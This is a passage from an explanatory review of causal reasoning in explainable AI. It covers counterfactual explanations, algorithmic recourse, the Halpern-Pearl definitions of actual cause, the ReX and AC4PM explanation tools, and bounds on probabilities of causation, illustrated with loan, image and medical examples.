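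In their review *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou and colleagues found little work connecting XAI with causal relations. They also conclude that the leading counterfactual algorithms have no basis in causal theory, and that these algorithms' explanations give spurious correlations instead of causes and effects.

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, replies with a definition from the philosopher James Woodward: X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. The inputs mentioned in a counterfactual explanation meet this condition when Y is the program's output, because changing them and leaving the rest alone changes the output. If the explanation changes several inputs together, Baron treats them as a single variable and calls each input part of a cause. He therefore holds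 that such explanations always contain causal information. Chou and colleagues' criticism is fair if a user takes the explanation to be about the world, but too strong as a claim about the program.

Baron's guarantee is slightly too generous. An explanation might change both an applicant's income and her postcode, even though the postcode has no effect on the score. Together the two changes reverse the decision, so by his definition the postcode is part of a cause. An exact solution to the optimisation problem would never change the postcode, because restoring the real one would shorten the distance without affecting the output. But practical searches do not always find the exact solution. Wachter and colleagues ran theirs from several random starting points because it could get stuck at a local minimum.

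The more serious gap is that the explanations can leave out factors that affect the decision. The lender tells the applicant about her savings but not her income, although a higher income would also have reversed the decision. Baron describes a dishonest bank that defines distance so that a change of race always counts as larger than a change in income, savings or debt. Race could then affect its decisions without appearing in an explanation. Someone deciding whether to contest a refusal needs to know whether the explanation omits such a factor.

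Baron therefore proposes giving people two lists, one of every cause of the output and another of practical changes they could make. Compiling the list of causes would require testing inputs singly and in combination. Twenty inputs can be combined in more than a million ways, each with many possible values, and Baron concedes that someone would have to show the computation is feasible.

Counterfactual explanations do better with a case described by McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*. A lender tells an applicant that his employment contract is too short, but its system would have rejected him anyway because of his ethnicity. A counterfactual search would have to change his ethnicity as well as his contract, since a longer contract alone would not have got him the loan, and this would expose the discrimination. However, developers often prevent the search from changing characteristics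 such as ethnicity, because people cannot act on them. If they do so here, the explanation will not reveal the discrimination.

### From explanations to actions

Algorithmic recourse means finding actions that would turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Karimi and colleagues argue that the nearest alternative inputs are a poor guide to such actions. In their example, a man earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and a lender requires his salary plus five times his balance to reach $225,000. An ordinary counterfactual explanation would give him two options: earn $100,000 or increase his balance to $30,000. But if people in his position save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 would also add $3,000 to his balance, and together these would meet the lender's requirement.

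Ordinary explanations can also recommend changes that do not work. Suppose a program predicts that a field at a higher altitude would yield more rice, with every other input the same. Temperature falls by roughly 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, and the cold could cancel the benefit. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the recommended inputs produces exactly the predicted alternative only if those inputs do not affect any others.

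They therefore search for the set of interventions that takes the least effort, instead of the nearest set of inputs. For each possible intervention, they use abduction, action and prediction to compute the person's new inputs, then check whether the program's decision changes. The applicant with a pass mark of 95 would learn that she needs an income of 52.5, not 65.

The method also requires deciding how each action affects the existing causes. If the applicant's family gave her money, the gift would add to her savings, but she would still save from her income, so the gift should not replace the savings equation. Some inputs can only be changed indirectly. A credit score, for example, changes with a person's salary and savings.

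Karimi and colleagues tested their method on German credit records. For a 32-year-old man whom the program rated a poor risk, the ordinary method recommended waiting six years, while theirs recommended waiting one year and asking to borrow $800 less. Across 50 people rated poor risks, the ordinary recommendations required on average 39% more effort when the program was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

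The direction of this result was guaranteed, because the paper had already proved that its method can never recommend a costlier action than an ordinary explanation that works. The sizes of the differences depend on how the paper measured cost and on causal equations that were fitted by linear regression and then treated as true. The advice was not tested by having people follow it and apply again.

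Beckers (2022) points out in *Causal Explanations and XAI* that recommending a smaller raise has its own risk. An applicant who hears that a raise to $85,000 is enough may decide that he can spend some of his savings, and then the lender will refuse him again. Beckers proposes that an explanation should also state which variables it holds at their actual values and which must be left to respond to their causes. The ordinary explanation assumes that the man's savings stay at $25,000, while the one with the smaller raise assumes that he goes on saving as before. Beckers proves that the distinction disappears if no input influences another, but he notes that this is rarely true.

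Developers present recourse as an explanation of a past decision, but people use it to plan for the next one. Karimi and colleagues use the same calculation to answer "Would I have got the loan with an income of 55?" and "Will I get it if I raise my income to 55?", and note that this assumes the causal laws stay the same.

The applicant's background factor, U, would also have to stay the same. If it was −5 because of a single medical bill, she may save more next year and need a smaller raise. Savings also take time to build up after a raise, and the lender may change its pass mark in the meantime. None of this affects the answer about her last application.

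Recourse also has to leave out causes that a person cannot change, even though they may matter most for judging the decision. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen et al., 2025) treats recourse as concerned only with the results of future actions, while its own explanations can involve changing any variable, including those nobody can act on. If a lender refuses an applicant because of her age, she may therefore have a good explanation but no recourse.

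More reliable recourse advice requires more causal knowledge. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a proof that guaranteeing recourse requires the full causal model. It also cites a method that uses only the causal graph to find actions with a high probability of success. The graph shows which variables influence which others, but not by how much.

### Programs that decide and programs that predict

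Even the right causal model of the inputs may not be enough if the program only approximates the process that produces the outcome, as in Zednik and Boelsen's diabetes case. Wachter and colleagues' second experiment used a network that estimated diabetes risk for women of Pima heritage. One explanation was that a woman's risk score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test had been 154.3. This explanation describes how the network behaves. With a causal model of how insulin, weight and blood sugar affect one another, the three steps would give more realistic inputs, but the result would still be a risk score. To find out whether a different insulin level would have prevented the disease, a doctor would need an equation for the disease itself.

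Bjøru and colleagues argue that a program's inputs always cause its prediction, but that it rarely makes sense to treat them as causes of the thing it predicts. Often the thing being predicted affects the inputs instead, as when a disease changes the result of a blood test.

An example from Beckers shows that the same explanation can be right or wrong depending on the program's role. In it, people with more than a million in savings rent a safe-deposit box at the bank, and all of them get loans. A program trained on past cases might learn that having a box guarantees a loan. If the program only predicts what the bank will do, advising an applicant to rent a box would be absurd, because the bank looks at income and savings. But if the bank uses the program to make the decision, the advice will work.

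Renting a box would not work for the bank, which wants borrowers who repay, because it makes nobody better able to repay. The bank's program decides who gets a loan but only predicts who will repay it. Both sides of Zednik and Boelsen's contrast can therefore apply to one program, depending on which outcome someone asks about.

### Keeping the laws and changing the background

The calculations so far override an equation and leave the background as it was. Computing a backtracking counterfactual instead means keeping every equation and working out how the background would have had to differ.

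For the original question about income, both approaches can give the same answer. Nothing else in the lender's model influences income, so a backtracking counterfactual assumes that she had whatever background would give her an income of 55. If her U were still −5, her score would again have been 100.

The approaches differ for savings, which depend on income. What would the applicant's score have been if her savings had been 22.5 instead of 15? An intervention sets savings to 22.5 and leaves her income at 40, so the score is 85. In a backtracking counterfactual, the extra savings must have come from somewhere, and the model allows several possibilities:

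- She was thriftier. Her U was 2.5, her income was still 40, and her score would have been 85.
- She earned more. Her income was 55, her U was still −5, and her score would have been 100.
- Both changed a little. Her income was 43, her U was 1, and her score would have been 88. This is the smallest departure from the facts if we measure it by adding the squares of the two changes.

The equations don't determine which alternative to use. An analyst should choose the first if they know that the applicant's salary could not have been higher, and the second if they regard thrift as a fixed trait.

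Interventions and backtracking suit different questions. If the applicant wonders what a gift of 7.5 from her family would have done, she needs an intervention, because a gift would not have changed her salary. If she wants to know what sort of applicant has savings of 22.5, backtracking is more natural. Backtracking can also start from the decision, to find what would have been different if she had scored 95. By the same measure, the answer is an income of 46.25 and a U of 1.25, which give savings of about 24.4. Wachter and colleagues' search also starts from the desired output, but it measures the change in the inputs and so does not account for how one input affects another.

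Backtracking, however, is a poor test of causation. In the garden example, the backtracking counterfactual "if the grass had been dry, the sprinkler would have been off" is true, even though dry grass does not switch off sprinklers. An intervention gives the right answer, because drying the grass in the model leaves the sprinkler running.

### Concepts and time series

The lender's program takes two meaningful numbers, but an image classifier takes thousands of pixels, and no single pixel would make a useful explanation. Bjøru and colleagues therefore apply causal reasoning to concepts, such as a person's age or hair colour. Their framework combines the classifier with a causal model of the concepts and a generator that turns a set of concepts into an image.

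Suppose a classifier does not label a photograph of a young man "wearing glasses", and someone asks whether it would have if he had been old. The causal model first computes what else would have changed with his age, such as his hair colour. The generator then produces the altered photograph, and the classifier labels it. Bjøru and colleagues calculate the probability that such a change would be enough to produce the other label, which they call the probability of sufficiency. When they do not fully know the causal equations, they calculate a range instead of a single probability.

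Bjøru and colleagues built a trial version for classifiers trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The explanations are reliable only if the added parts, such as the generator, are accurate. If the generator makes older faces slightly blurred and the classifier reacts to the blur, the effect of the blur will be wrongly attributed to age. The researchers stress that users have to interpret an explanation under the same assumptions used to produce it.

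Time adds a different complication, because a person's present condition depends partly on her past condition. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (Dhami and Kersting, 2025) extends a method for answering questions such as "Why is Hans's mobility below average?" The original method produces the answer that his health is bad, mostly because he is old, although his nutrition is good. It compares each of Hans's values with the average, then checks whether the known causal influences go in the right direction. The extended version lets today's health depend on yesterday's and arranges the causes in a tree, which can run backwards from an event to its causes or forwards to its effects.

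Dhami and Kersting say that "why" in their method is not directly tied to counterfactuals, so an explanation can leave out part of the cause, as it does in the loan example. Suppose that the average applicant earns 50 and has savings of 25. The applicant who earns 40 has savings of 15, and the method would explain that her savings are low because her income is low. But with an average income, her savings would still be only 20. The remaining gap of 5 comes from her U of −5, which the explanation cannot mention because U is not named in the causal graph.

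## Deciding which events were actual causes

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when something else would have caused the same outcome. Halpern and Pearl designed their definitions of actual cause to handle such cases, and researchers now use the definitions to explain the outputs of AI systems.

### Two cases where the but-for test fails

Suppose that a lender refuses any application that shows high debt or lacks a document:

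refused = high debt OR missing document.

One application has both defects, high debt and a missing document. The applicant would still have been turned down if she had corrected only one of them, so neither is a but-for cause, and the test implies that neither caused the refusal. This is overdetermination, in which two or more events were each enough for the outcome.

In preemption, one event produces the outcome before another can. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use a well-known example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Both throws are accurate, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. The model has three equations:

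Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws AND NOT Suzy hits

shatters = Suzy hits OR Billy hits

The second equation represents Suzy's rock getting there first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw is not a but-for cause. His throw isn't one either. But most people would say that her throw broke the bottle and his did not, whereas the two defects in the loan application seem to have the same causal status.

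### The Halpern–Pearl conditions

Halpern and Pearl solve the problem by letting the analyst hold some other facts fixed while running the but-for test. In the most recent version of their definition, a set of events X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- AC1. The events in X and the outcome all happened.
- AC2. The outcome would not have happened if the events in X had been different while some set W of other variables kept the values they actually had. W can be empty.
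- AC3. X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC2.

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test.

For Suzy's throw, let W contain "Billy hits", which was false because the bottle had already shattered when his rock arrived. If we cancel her throw and keep "Billy hits" false, nothing hits the bottle and it stays whole, so her throw is a cause. If we cancel Billy's throw instead, the bottle still shatters whatever else we hold fixed, because Suzy's rock hit it, so his throw is not a cause by itself. It is not part of a larger cause either, because any set that passes AC2 with his throw in it also passes without it.

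In the loan case, high debt alone does not satisfy AC2. The only other fact to hold fixed is the missing document, and while it is missing, the lender would refuse the loan even if the debt were low. Changing both facts would have led to approval, but changing only one would not, so the cause is the high debt and the missing document together.

### Three versions of the definition

Baier and colleagues distinguish three versions of the definition (original, updated and modified), which differ mainly in AC2. The conditions above come from the modified version.

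The original version lets the analyst give the variables in W values that they did not actually have. To limit this freedom, it requires the outcome to still happen when X keeps its actual value and W has its new values, even if the analyst restores any of the remaining variables to their actual values. In the loan example, if we suppose the applicant had supplied the document, the refusal depends on her debt, so high debt is a cause. By the same reasoning, the missing document is also a cause. The pair is not a cause, because it is not minimal. Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2002), in *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*, reach the same conclusion about two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. They also cite a theorem that an actual cause in the original version is always a single event.

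Hopkins and Pearl showed in 2003 that the original version allows too much. A different lending rule illustrates the problem:

refused = missing document OR (high debt AND unstable income).

An applicant with high debt, a stable income and a missing document was refused. Her debt did not contribute to the refusal, because her income was stable. But the original version lets us imagine that her income was unstable and that she had supplied the document. In that case the refusal would depend on her debt, so the original version counts her debt as a cause.

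The updated version prevents this by requiring the outcome to occur even when the analyst makes only some of the changes in W. If the applicant supplies the document and her income stays stable, the lender approves the loan, so her debt is not a cause. The modified version does not allow the imagined changes at all.

| Case | But-for test | Original | Updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two defects, each enough for refusal | Neither | Each defect | Each defect | Only the pair |
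| Missing document, high debt, stable income | Missing document | Missing document; also high debt | Missing document | Missing document |
| Suzy and Billy | Neither throw | Suzy's throw | Suzy's throw | Suzy's throw |

In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), Halpern proves that the modified version is the strictest, since any event that is part of a cause under it is also a cause under the other two. He notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause in the modified version. Someone who says that high debt caused the refusal may therefore mean that the debt is part of the pair.

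Halpern knows of no convincing argument that one definition is right, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. The modified version is more useful to the loan applicant. If the lender told her only that her debt had caused the refusal, she might pay it off and still not get the loan.

### Degree of responsibility

In *Responsibility and blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure of how close an event came to making the difference by itself, which a yes-or-no verdict does not show. An event's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. An event that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

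Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. If five voters switched sides, the result would be 6–5, and each remaining vote for the winner would be decisive. So k is 5, and each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate instead wins 6–5, k is 0 and each voter in the majority has a responsibility of 1. A but-for cause always has k = 0. The review by Carloni and colleagues gives k = 1 for this case, which must be a misprint, since the formula would then give a responsibility of 1/2.

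In the 6–5 election, each of the six majority voters has a responsibility of 1, for a total of 6, so these numbers are not shares of the outcome.

For the modified definition, the formula becomes 1/(|X| + |W|), where |X| is the number of events in the cause and |W| is the number of variables held fixed, with both chosen to make the total as small as possible. The voters' scores stay the same, because reversing an 11–0 result takes six voters. The two defects in the loan application get 1/2 each. Suzy's throw also gets 1/2, even though hers was the only rock that hit the bottle, because the test involves holding one fact fixed. A low score therefore does not always mean that other events helped to produce the outcome.

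### Objections about variables and normality

Critics object that the verdicts depend on which variables the analyst chooses. If we leave out "Suzy hits" and "Billy hits", the model of the bottle reduces to

shatters = Suzy throws OR Billy throws.

This has the same form as the loan equation, so under the modified definition, the cause is now the pair of throws. Billy's throw becomes part of the cause even though only the description of the events has changed.

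Halpern and Pearl's general reply is that people should then argue about which model is better. This works well here because the smaller model cannot distinguish Suzy's rock arriving first from both rocks arriving together, so anyone who knows hers arrived first has a reason to reject that model.

The reply is less helpful to someone who cannot see what the model leaves out. The lender's program might check debt first and stop as soon as it finds a reason to refuse. It would then never look for the missing document, so the debt would preempt the missing document just as Suzy's rock preempts Billy's. An outsider who sees only applications and decisions would find the same pattern if the program checked both.

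The definitions also ignore what is normal. Suppose that a server stays safe if its firewall is on or nobody attacks it:

safe = firewall on OR no attack.

One day the firewall is on and nobody attacks. The equation again has the same form as the loan equation, so the firewall is a cause of the server's safety under the original version and part of a cause under the modified version. Few people would agree, since there was no attack for it to stop.

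Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, treats such mismatches with ordinary judgement as a serious defect and concludes that causality must involve more than the equations. He adds defaults, which are assumptions about what normally happens, and considers only alternatives that are at least as normal as what actually happened. If attacks are abnormal, this rules out imagining one, so the firewall is no longer a cause. A complete application with low debt is normal, so the verdict on the loan stays the same.

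This repair handles the example, but people can disagree about what counts as normal. An engineer whose servers are attacked most days could reasonably call an attack normal and count the firewall as a cause. "Normal" can also mean frequent or proper, and psychologists have studied how both affect people's judgements of cause.

### Explanations for a particular listener

Halpern and Pearl define an explanation relative to the situations the listener considers possible. Under the original conditions, as Eiter and Lukasiewicz set them out, the outcome must occur in all of those situations, and the proposed explanation must be a cause of it in each situation where the explanation is true. The explanation must also be minimal, and it must be true in some of the situations and false in others, so that the listener learns something from it.

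Suppose the applicant knows only that the lender refused her. She thinks her debt was too high, a document was missing, or both. Then "Your debt was too high" and "A document was missing" are each an explanation. If she already knew her debt was high, mentioning it would fail the last condition.

Chockler and Halpern use a later definition, which combines necessity with sufficiency:

- Necessity. In every situation the listener considers possible where the explanation and the outcome both hold, at least one event in the explanation is part of an actual cause.
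- Sufficiency. Making the explanation true produces the outcome in every situation the listener considers possible.

An explanation must again be minimal. Few explanations meet both requirements in every case, so Chockler and Halpern also allow partial explanations, which meet them with stated probabilities.

Chockler and Halpern use Halpern's definition of explanation to criticise a stricter one that Mothilal and colleagues had applied to AI in 2021. Suppose a candidate needs only one of three votes to win. By Halpern's definition, voter A's vote for the candidate is an explanation of the win. The stricter definition accepts only all three votes together, because if everyone voted for the candidate, no smaller set of votes would be an actual cause. Likewise, a classifier might recognise a cat from its ears and nose alone, or from its tail and hind paws. Chockler and Halpern consider each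 pair an acceptable explanation, but the stricter definition would require the explanation to include all four features.

Exact answers can take a long time to compute, because any subset of a proposed cause might show that the cause is not minimal. Eiter and Lukasiewicz report that, under the original definitions, deciding whether something is a cause is Σ₂ᴾ-complete and deciding whether it is an explanation is Σ₃ᴾ-complete. Computer scientists believe both classes are harder than NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether something is a cause is easier under the modified definition, but still intractable in general.

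Some cases are still tractable. Eiter and Lukasiewicz prove that a computer can decide in polynomial time whether one event caused another if the relevant causal graph is a tree in which each variable has a limited number of values and direct causes. Parreaux and colleagues compare an actual run of a system with the most similar runs that avoid the suspected cause, and they also obtain polynomial-time checks for three measures of similarity. However, something can be a cause under one measure and not under another, so the user has to justify the choice of measure.

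### Finding a region that is enough

Image classifiers have far too many pixels for an exact search. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, therefore developed ReX, a tool that finds approximate explanations without access to a classifier's internal workings. Their causal model has one variable for each pixel, which is either visible or masked, and one for whether the classifier still gives the original label. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce the label when everything else is masked. ReX searches for one as follows:

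1. It divides the image at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier on combinations of them, with the rest masked.
2. It scores the rectangles for responsibility and divides the important ones again. It stops when a piece has fewer than 10 pixels or all four pieces have the same score.
3. It repeats the process, by default from 20 random starting divisions, and averages the scores for each pixel.
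4. Starting from a fully masked image, it reveals the highest-scoring pixels first and stops when the classifier gives the original label.

In *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a part that is enough for the label by itself scores 1, and if the smallest sufficient set has five parts, each scores 1/5. Chockler and colleagues define responsibility in the same way, but their pseudocode uses 1/(k+1), where k is the number of masked parts. Read literally, the pseudocode can give different scores. If the label requires two rectangles together, the definition gives each 1/2 and the pseudocode gives each 1. If either rectangle is enough alone, the definition gives each 1 and the pseudocode gives each 1/2. The difference could affect the size of the final region, but not whether it is enough for the label, because ReX checks that by running the classifier.

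Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with up to eight other tools on three classifiers and four image collections. They ranked pixels by each tool's scores, then revealed them in that order until the classifier gave its original label. For a ResNet50 classifier on ImageNet photographs, ReX needed an average of 3.3% of the image. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal layers, needed 4.9%. LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, needed 6.5%, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, needed 67%.

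ReX found the smallest regions for every classifier and collection, but the paper's summary figure of 3–5% of the image holds for only two of the three classifiers. For the third, a vision transformer, ReX needed between 14% and 22%. LIME also did better than ReX on that classifier in a test of how quickly confidence rises as pixels appear in ranked order. The size comparison somewhat favours ReX because it is the only one of the tools designed to find small sufficient regions.

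In another test, the researchers pasted patches onto photographs without changing the label, then measured how much of each explanation lay outside the patch. ReX scored highest on ResNet50, at 97%. But KernelSHAP scored 92% while keeping two thirds of the image, so a high score on this test is not hard to get.

### What a sufficient region leaves out

One photograph of a starfish had four separate regions that were each enough to produce the label "starfish". This is another case of overdetermination. If any one region were masked, the others would still produce the label, so none of them is a but-for cause.

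Chockler and colleagues prove that their explanations correspond to actual causes, but the proof starts from a fully masked image and shows that hiding the region is a cause of that image not getting the label. For the original photograph, the causes under the modified definition are the pixels that would have to change for the label to disappear, and those would have to include some from all four regions.

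In the loan example, applying the ReX definition would mean starting from an application with no defects and finding that high debt alone is enough for a refusal. This is correct but would not tell the applicant that she must also supply the document. ReX can partly solve this problem by searching for further sufficient regions. A follow-up paper, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), also evaluates what it calls complete explanations, which are generally larger than sufficient ones and contain more information.

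*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) acknowledges that virtually every masked image ReX creates is out of distribution, or unlike the images the classifier was trained on. This resembles the problem of normality, because a patch of starfish on a blank background is an abnormal photograph, and the classifier's reaction to it may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary ones.

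ReX also treats pixels as causally independent. Chockler and colleagues defend this as accurate because covering one part of a picture does not alter the rest. Their defence works for questions about the classifier, since an engineer can edit each pixel separately, but it would not work for questions about the scene, where moving one object may change the shadows on another. Chockler and Halpern think there may be causal connections between pixels and say that no current method accounts for them.

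### Tumours, absences and an eyeball

Explaining why a classifier found nothing is harder than explaining why it found something. A brain tumour could appear anywhere, so when a classifier reports "no tumour", every pixel matters about equally, and tools that rank pixels by importance can't produce a useful ranking. Chockler and Halpern argue that Halpern's definition can still handle these cases, because a good explanation would show that no likely site contained a tumour.

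Nearly all brain scans show no tumour, which complicates this. Almost any single pixel would count as a good partial explanation of "no tumour", because the output is very likely to be "no tumour" whatever that pixel looks like, and changing it along with some others could produce "tumour".

Chockler and Halpern propose calculating the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency among patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and requiring both to be very close to 1. An explanation would then have to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites. If doctors know the minimum size of a tumour, a net of healthy pixels spaced more closely than that would also rule out a tumour.

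These suggestions are sensible, but Chockler and Halpern did not test them on a classifier. The first also makes the explanation depend on which patients are in the comparison group. The same scan could therefore have different explanations at a specialist clinic and in a general screening programme, even if both used the same classifier.

ReX has exposed a possible fault in a classifier that finds tumours. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, shows two brain scans that a model correctly classified as cancerous. In one, the region that ReX found largely coincided with the tumour. In the other, the region was the patient's eyeball, so according to CHAI the eyeball, not the tumour, caused the model's verdict. Such shortcuts are common enough in brain imaging that researchers often digitally remove eyes and skulls from scans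 before training.

CHAI concludes that the model was using the eyeball instead of the tumour. The ReX result supports only the slightly weaker conclusion that the eyeball was enough for the verdict. The tumour might also have been enough, as with the starfish. An engineer could check by masking the eyeball and rerunning the model. If the verdict remained "cancer", the model would not have depended on the eyeball for this patient, although it could still be wrong about a healthy patient with a similar eye.

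### Inputs that depend on one another

The steps in a medical or business process, unlike the pixels in an image, are not easy to change separately. Companies and hospitals use process monitors to predict how a case will end from its trace, the sequence of events so far. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose multi-organ failure causes a cardiac arrest and then death. Deleting only the cardiac arrest from the record might change the prediction, but it ignores that the organ failure would have caused the arrest anyway.

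Their tool, AC4PM, therefore considers only traces that the process could produce. A neural network trained on past cases generates 100 traces similar to the one under investigation, which the tool adds to the existing data. The tool looks for traces with a different prediction and, for each, finds the shortest opening section such that every trace in the data beginning with it has the new prediction. The events in that section that differ from the original trace are a candidate cause. The tool rejects the candidate if it finds that changing only some of those events is enough to change the prediction. Events that belong to smaller causes get higher responsibility scores. The formula gives a lone but-for event a score of 1/2 instead of the 1 that the definition requires, but this does not change the ranking.

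Restricting the search to possible traces can make a preempted event count as part of the cause. Yaacov and colleagues criticise counterfactual explanations for missing preemption, but their own algorithm always leaves W empty, because holding later events fixed could produce a trace that never occurs. The algorithm needs W to distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. Testing Suzy's throw means imagining that Billy throws accurately and nothing gets in the way, yet his rock still doesn't hit the bottle. If that scenario is excluded, the bottle survives only when neither of them throws, so both throws become parts of the cause. Yaacov and colleagues acknowledge that leaving W empty can overstate responsibility, and they plan to take W into account in future work.

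AC4PM was tested against LIME and KernelSHAP on 22 datasets from real event logs, the largest with almost 130,000 traces. Two kinds of monitor were trained for each dataset, a neural network and a set of decision trees. Each method explained 10 correct predictions from each monitor, repeating every explanation 10 times with different random seeds. The tests measured how similar the repeated explanations were and what fraction of the trace each explanation needed to reproduce the prediction.

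| Result, out of 22 datasets | Neural network | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| AC4PM had the most stable explanations | 13 | 7, and tied on 1 |
| AC4PM had the smallest explanations | 18 | 14 |
| KernelSHAP ran out of memory | 12 | 12 |

Yaacov and colleagues claim that AC4PM was the most stable on most datasets for both kinds of monitor, but their figures support this only for the neural network. In most cases where AC4PM came first, KernelSHAP had run out of memory. On the 10 datasets that all three tools could handle, AC4PM was the most stable on one with the neural network and tied for first on one with the decision trees.

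The evidence that AC4PM gives smaller explanations is stronger, but the tool was slow on long traces. On the dataset where it was slowest, it averaged about 11 minutes per explanation, compared with 41 seconds for LIME. Neither stability nor size shows that an explanation is correct, since a tool can name the same few wrong events every time. Yaacov and colleagues leave comparison with known correct explanations to future work.

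## How probable it is that one event caused another

To apply Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause, an analyst needs to know the equations and the facts of the case. When part of the background is unknown, as the rain was in the garden, the analyst can only ask how probable it is that one event caused another. Data often narrow that probability to a range without determining its exact value.

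### Necessity and sufficiency

Let X be 1 if a person had some exposure and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if not. Y₁ is the outcome the person would have with the exposure, and Y₀ is the outcome they would have without it. The probability of causation, or probability of necessity, is

P(Y₀ = 0 given X = 1, Y = 1).

It concerns someone who had both the exposure and the outcome, and it is the probability that they would have escaped the outcome without the exposure. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, also define a probability of sufficiency,

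P(Y₁ = 1 given X = 0, Y = 0).

This concerns someone who had neither, and it is the probability that the exposure would have produced the outcome in them.

The 0.8 for the sprinkler in the garden example was its probability of necessity. Its probability of sufficiency is 1, because turning the sprinkler on always wets dry grass.

The probability of necessity adds uncertainty to the but-for test, so it fails in the same cases. For example, it is 0 for each of the loan application's two defects. Tian and Pearl accept that both measures are too crude when a cause works through several stages, as Suzy's throw does.

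### Two populations with the same trial results

Suppose a very large randomised trial finds that half of the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. At least two very different populations could produce this result.

| Type of patient | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers with or without the drug | 50% | 0% |
| Recovers with neither | 50% | 0% |
| Recovers only with the drug | 0% | 50% |
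| Recovers only without the drug | 0% | 50% |

In population A, the drug affects nobody. A treated patient who recovered would have recovered anyway, so the probability that the drug caused the recovery is 0. In population B, the drug cures half the patients and harms the other half. No treated patient who recovered would have recovered without the drug, so the probability is 1.

A doctor would forecast a 50% chance of recovery for a new patient in either population, with or without the drug. A larger trial would not help distinguish the populations, because they differ only in how a patient's outcome with the drug relates to the same patient's outcome without it, and a trial observes only one of those outcomes for each patient. Giving a patient the drug in one illness and withholding it in the next would reveal the patient's type only if the two illnesses were alike in every way that affects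 recovery.

### What the risks alone can show

A trial cannot determine the probability of causation exactly, but it can often put bounds on it. Suppose that 90% of workers exposed to a solvent develop a rash, compared with 30% of unexposed workers. Suppose also that there is no confounding, meaning that which workers were exposed is unrelated to how they would respond.

Let c be the share of workers who would get the rash only if exposed to the solvent. The 90% who would get it if exposed consist of these workers and those who would get it either way. At most 30% would get it either way, because only 30% would get it without the solvent, so c is at least 0.6. It is at most 0.7, because only 70% of workers would avoid the rash without the solvent. A worker who was exposed and has the rash belongs to the 90%, so the probability that the solvent caused it is c/0.9, which lies between 0.67 and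 0.78.

The same reasoning gives the general bounds on the probability of causation:

- It is at least max(0, 1 − 1/RR).
- It is at most min(1, P(Y = 0 given X = 0) / P(Y = 1 given X = 1)).

RR is the risk ratio, the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. For the solvent, it is 3. Tian and Pearl show that these bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or stronger assumptions. In the drug example, the risk ratio is 1 and the bounds run from 0 to 1, so the trial doesn't narrow the range of possible probabilities.

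*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) applies the bounds to Ann's headache. With the trial's recovery rates of 30% and 12%, the probability that aspirin cured her is between 0.6 and 1. She may have recovered even without it, but that is less likely.

An exposure can be very unlikely to cause an outcome and still be the probable cause once the outcome has occurred. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (Musio and Dawid, 2023) illustrates this with two 20-year-old men. Sven is deciding whether to have a COVID-19 vaccine, and his estimated risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, is about 3 in 10,000 if he does. Anders had the vaccine and developed myocarditis. From the same Nordic data, Musio and Dawid estimate a probability of at least 0.97 that the vaccine caused it. Both estimates could be wrong if confounding has distorted the data.

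### Assumptions and data that narrow the bounds

The most common extra assumption is monotonicity, which means the exposure never prevents the outcome. If the solvent never prevents a rash, all of the 30% who would get one without it would also get one with it. That leaves exactly 60% who get the rash only because of the solvent, so the probability of causation is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. In general, if there is no confounding, monotonicity makes the probability equal to the lower bound, 1 − 1/RR.

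Tian and Pearl point out that epidemiologists often report this figure as the "attributable fraction" without stating the assumptions that would justify the name. In the drug example, monotonicity rules out population B and gives a probability of 0, but the trial did not establish whether the drug harms anyone. A trial can refute monotonicity by finding that an exposure lowers the overall risk, but cannot confirm it. Dawid and colleagues call the assumption "perhaps overstrong" and prefer to collect more information.

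One kind of information is a covariate, a characteristic such as sex that people have before the exposure. Suppose all the treated women in the drug trial recovered and none of the untreated women did, while the men showed the reverse. The patients would then have to belong to population B. But if men and women had the same results, the question would stay open, because the patients helped by the drug might differ from the others in a way nobody recorded.

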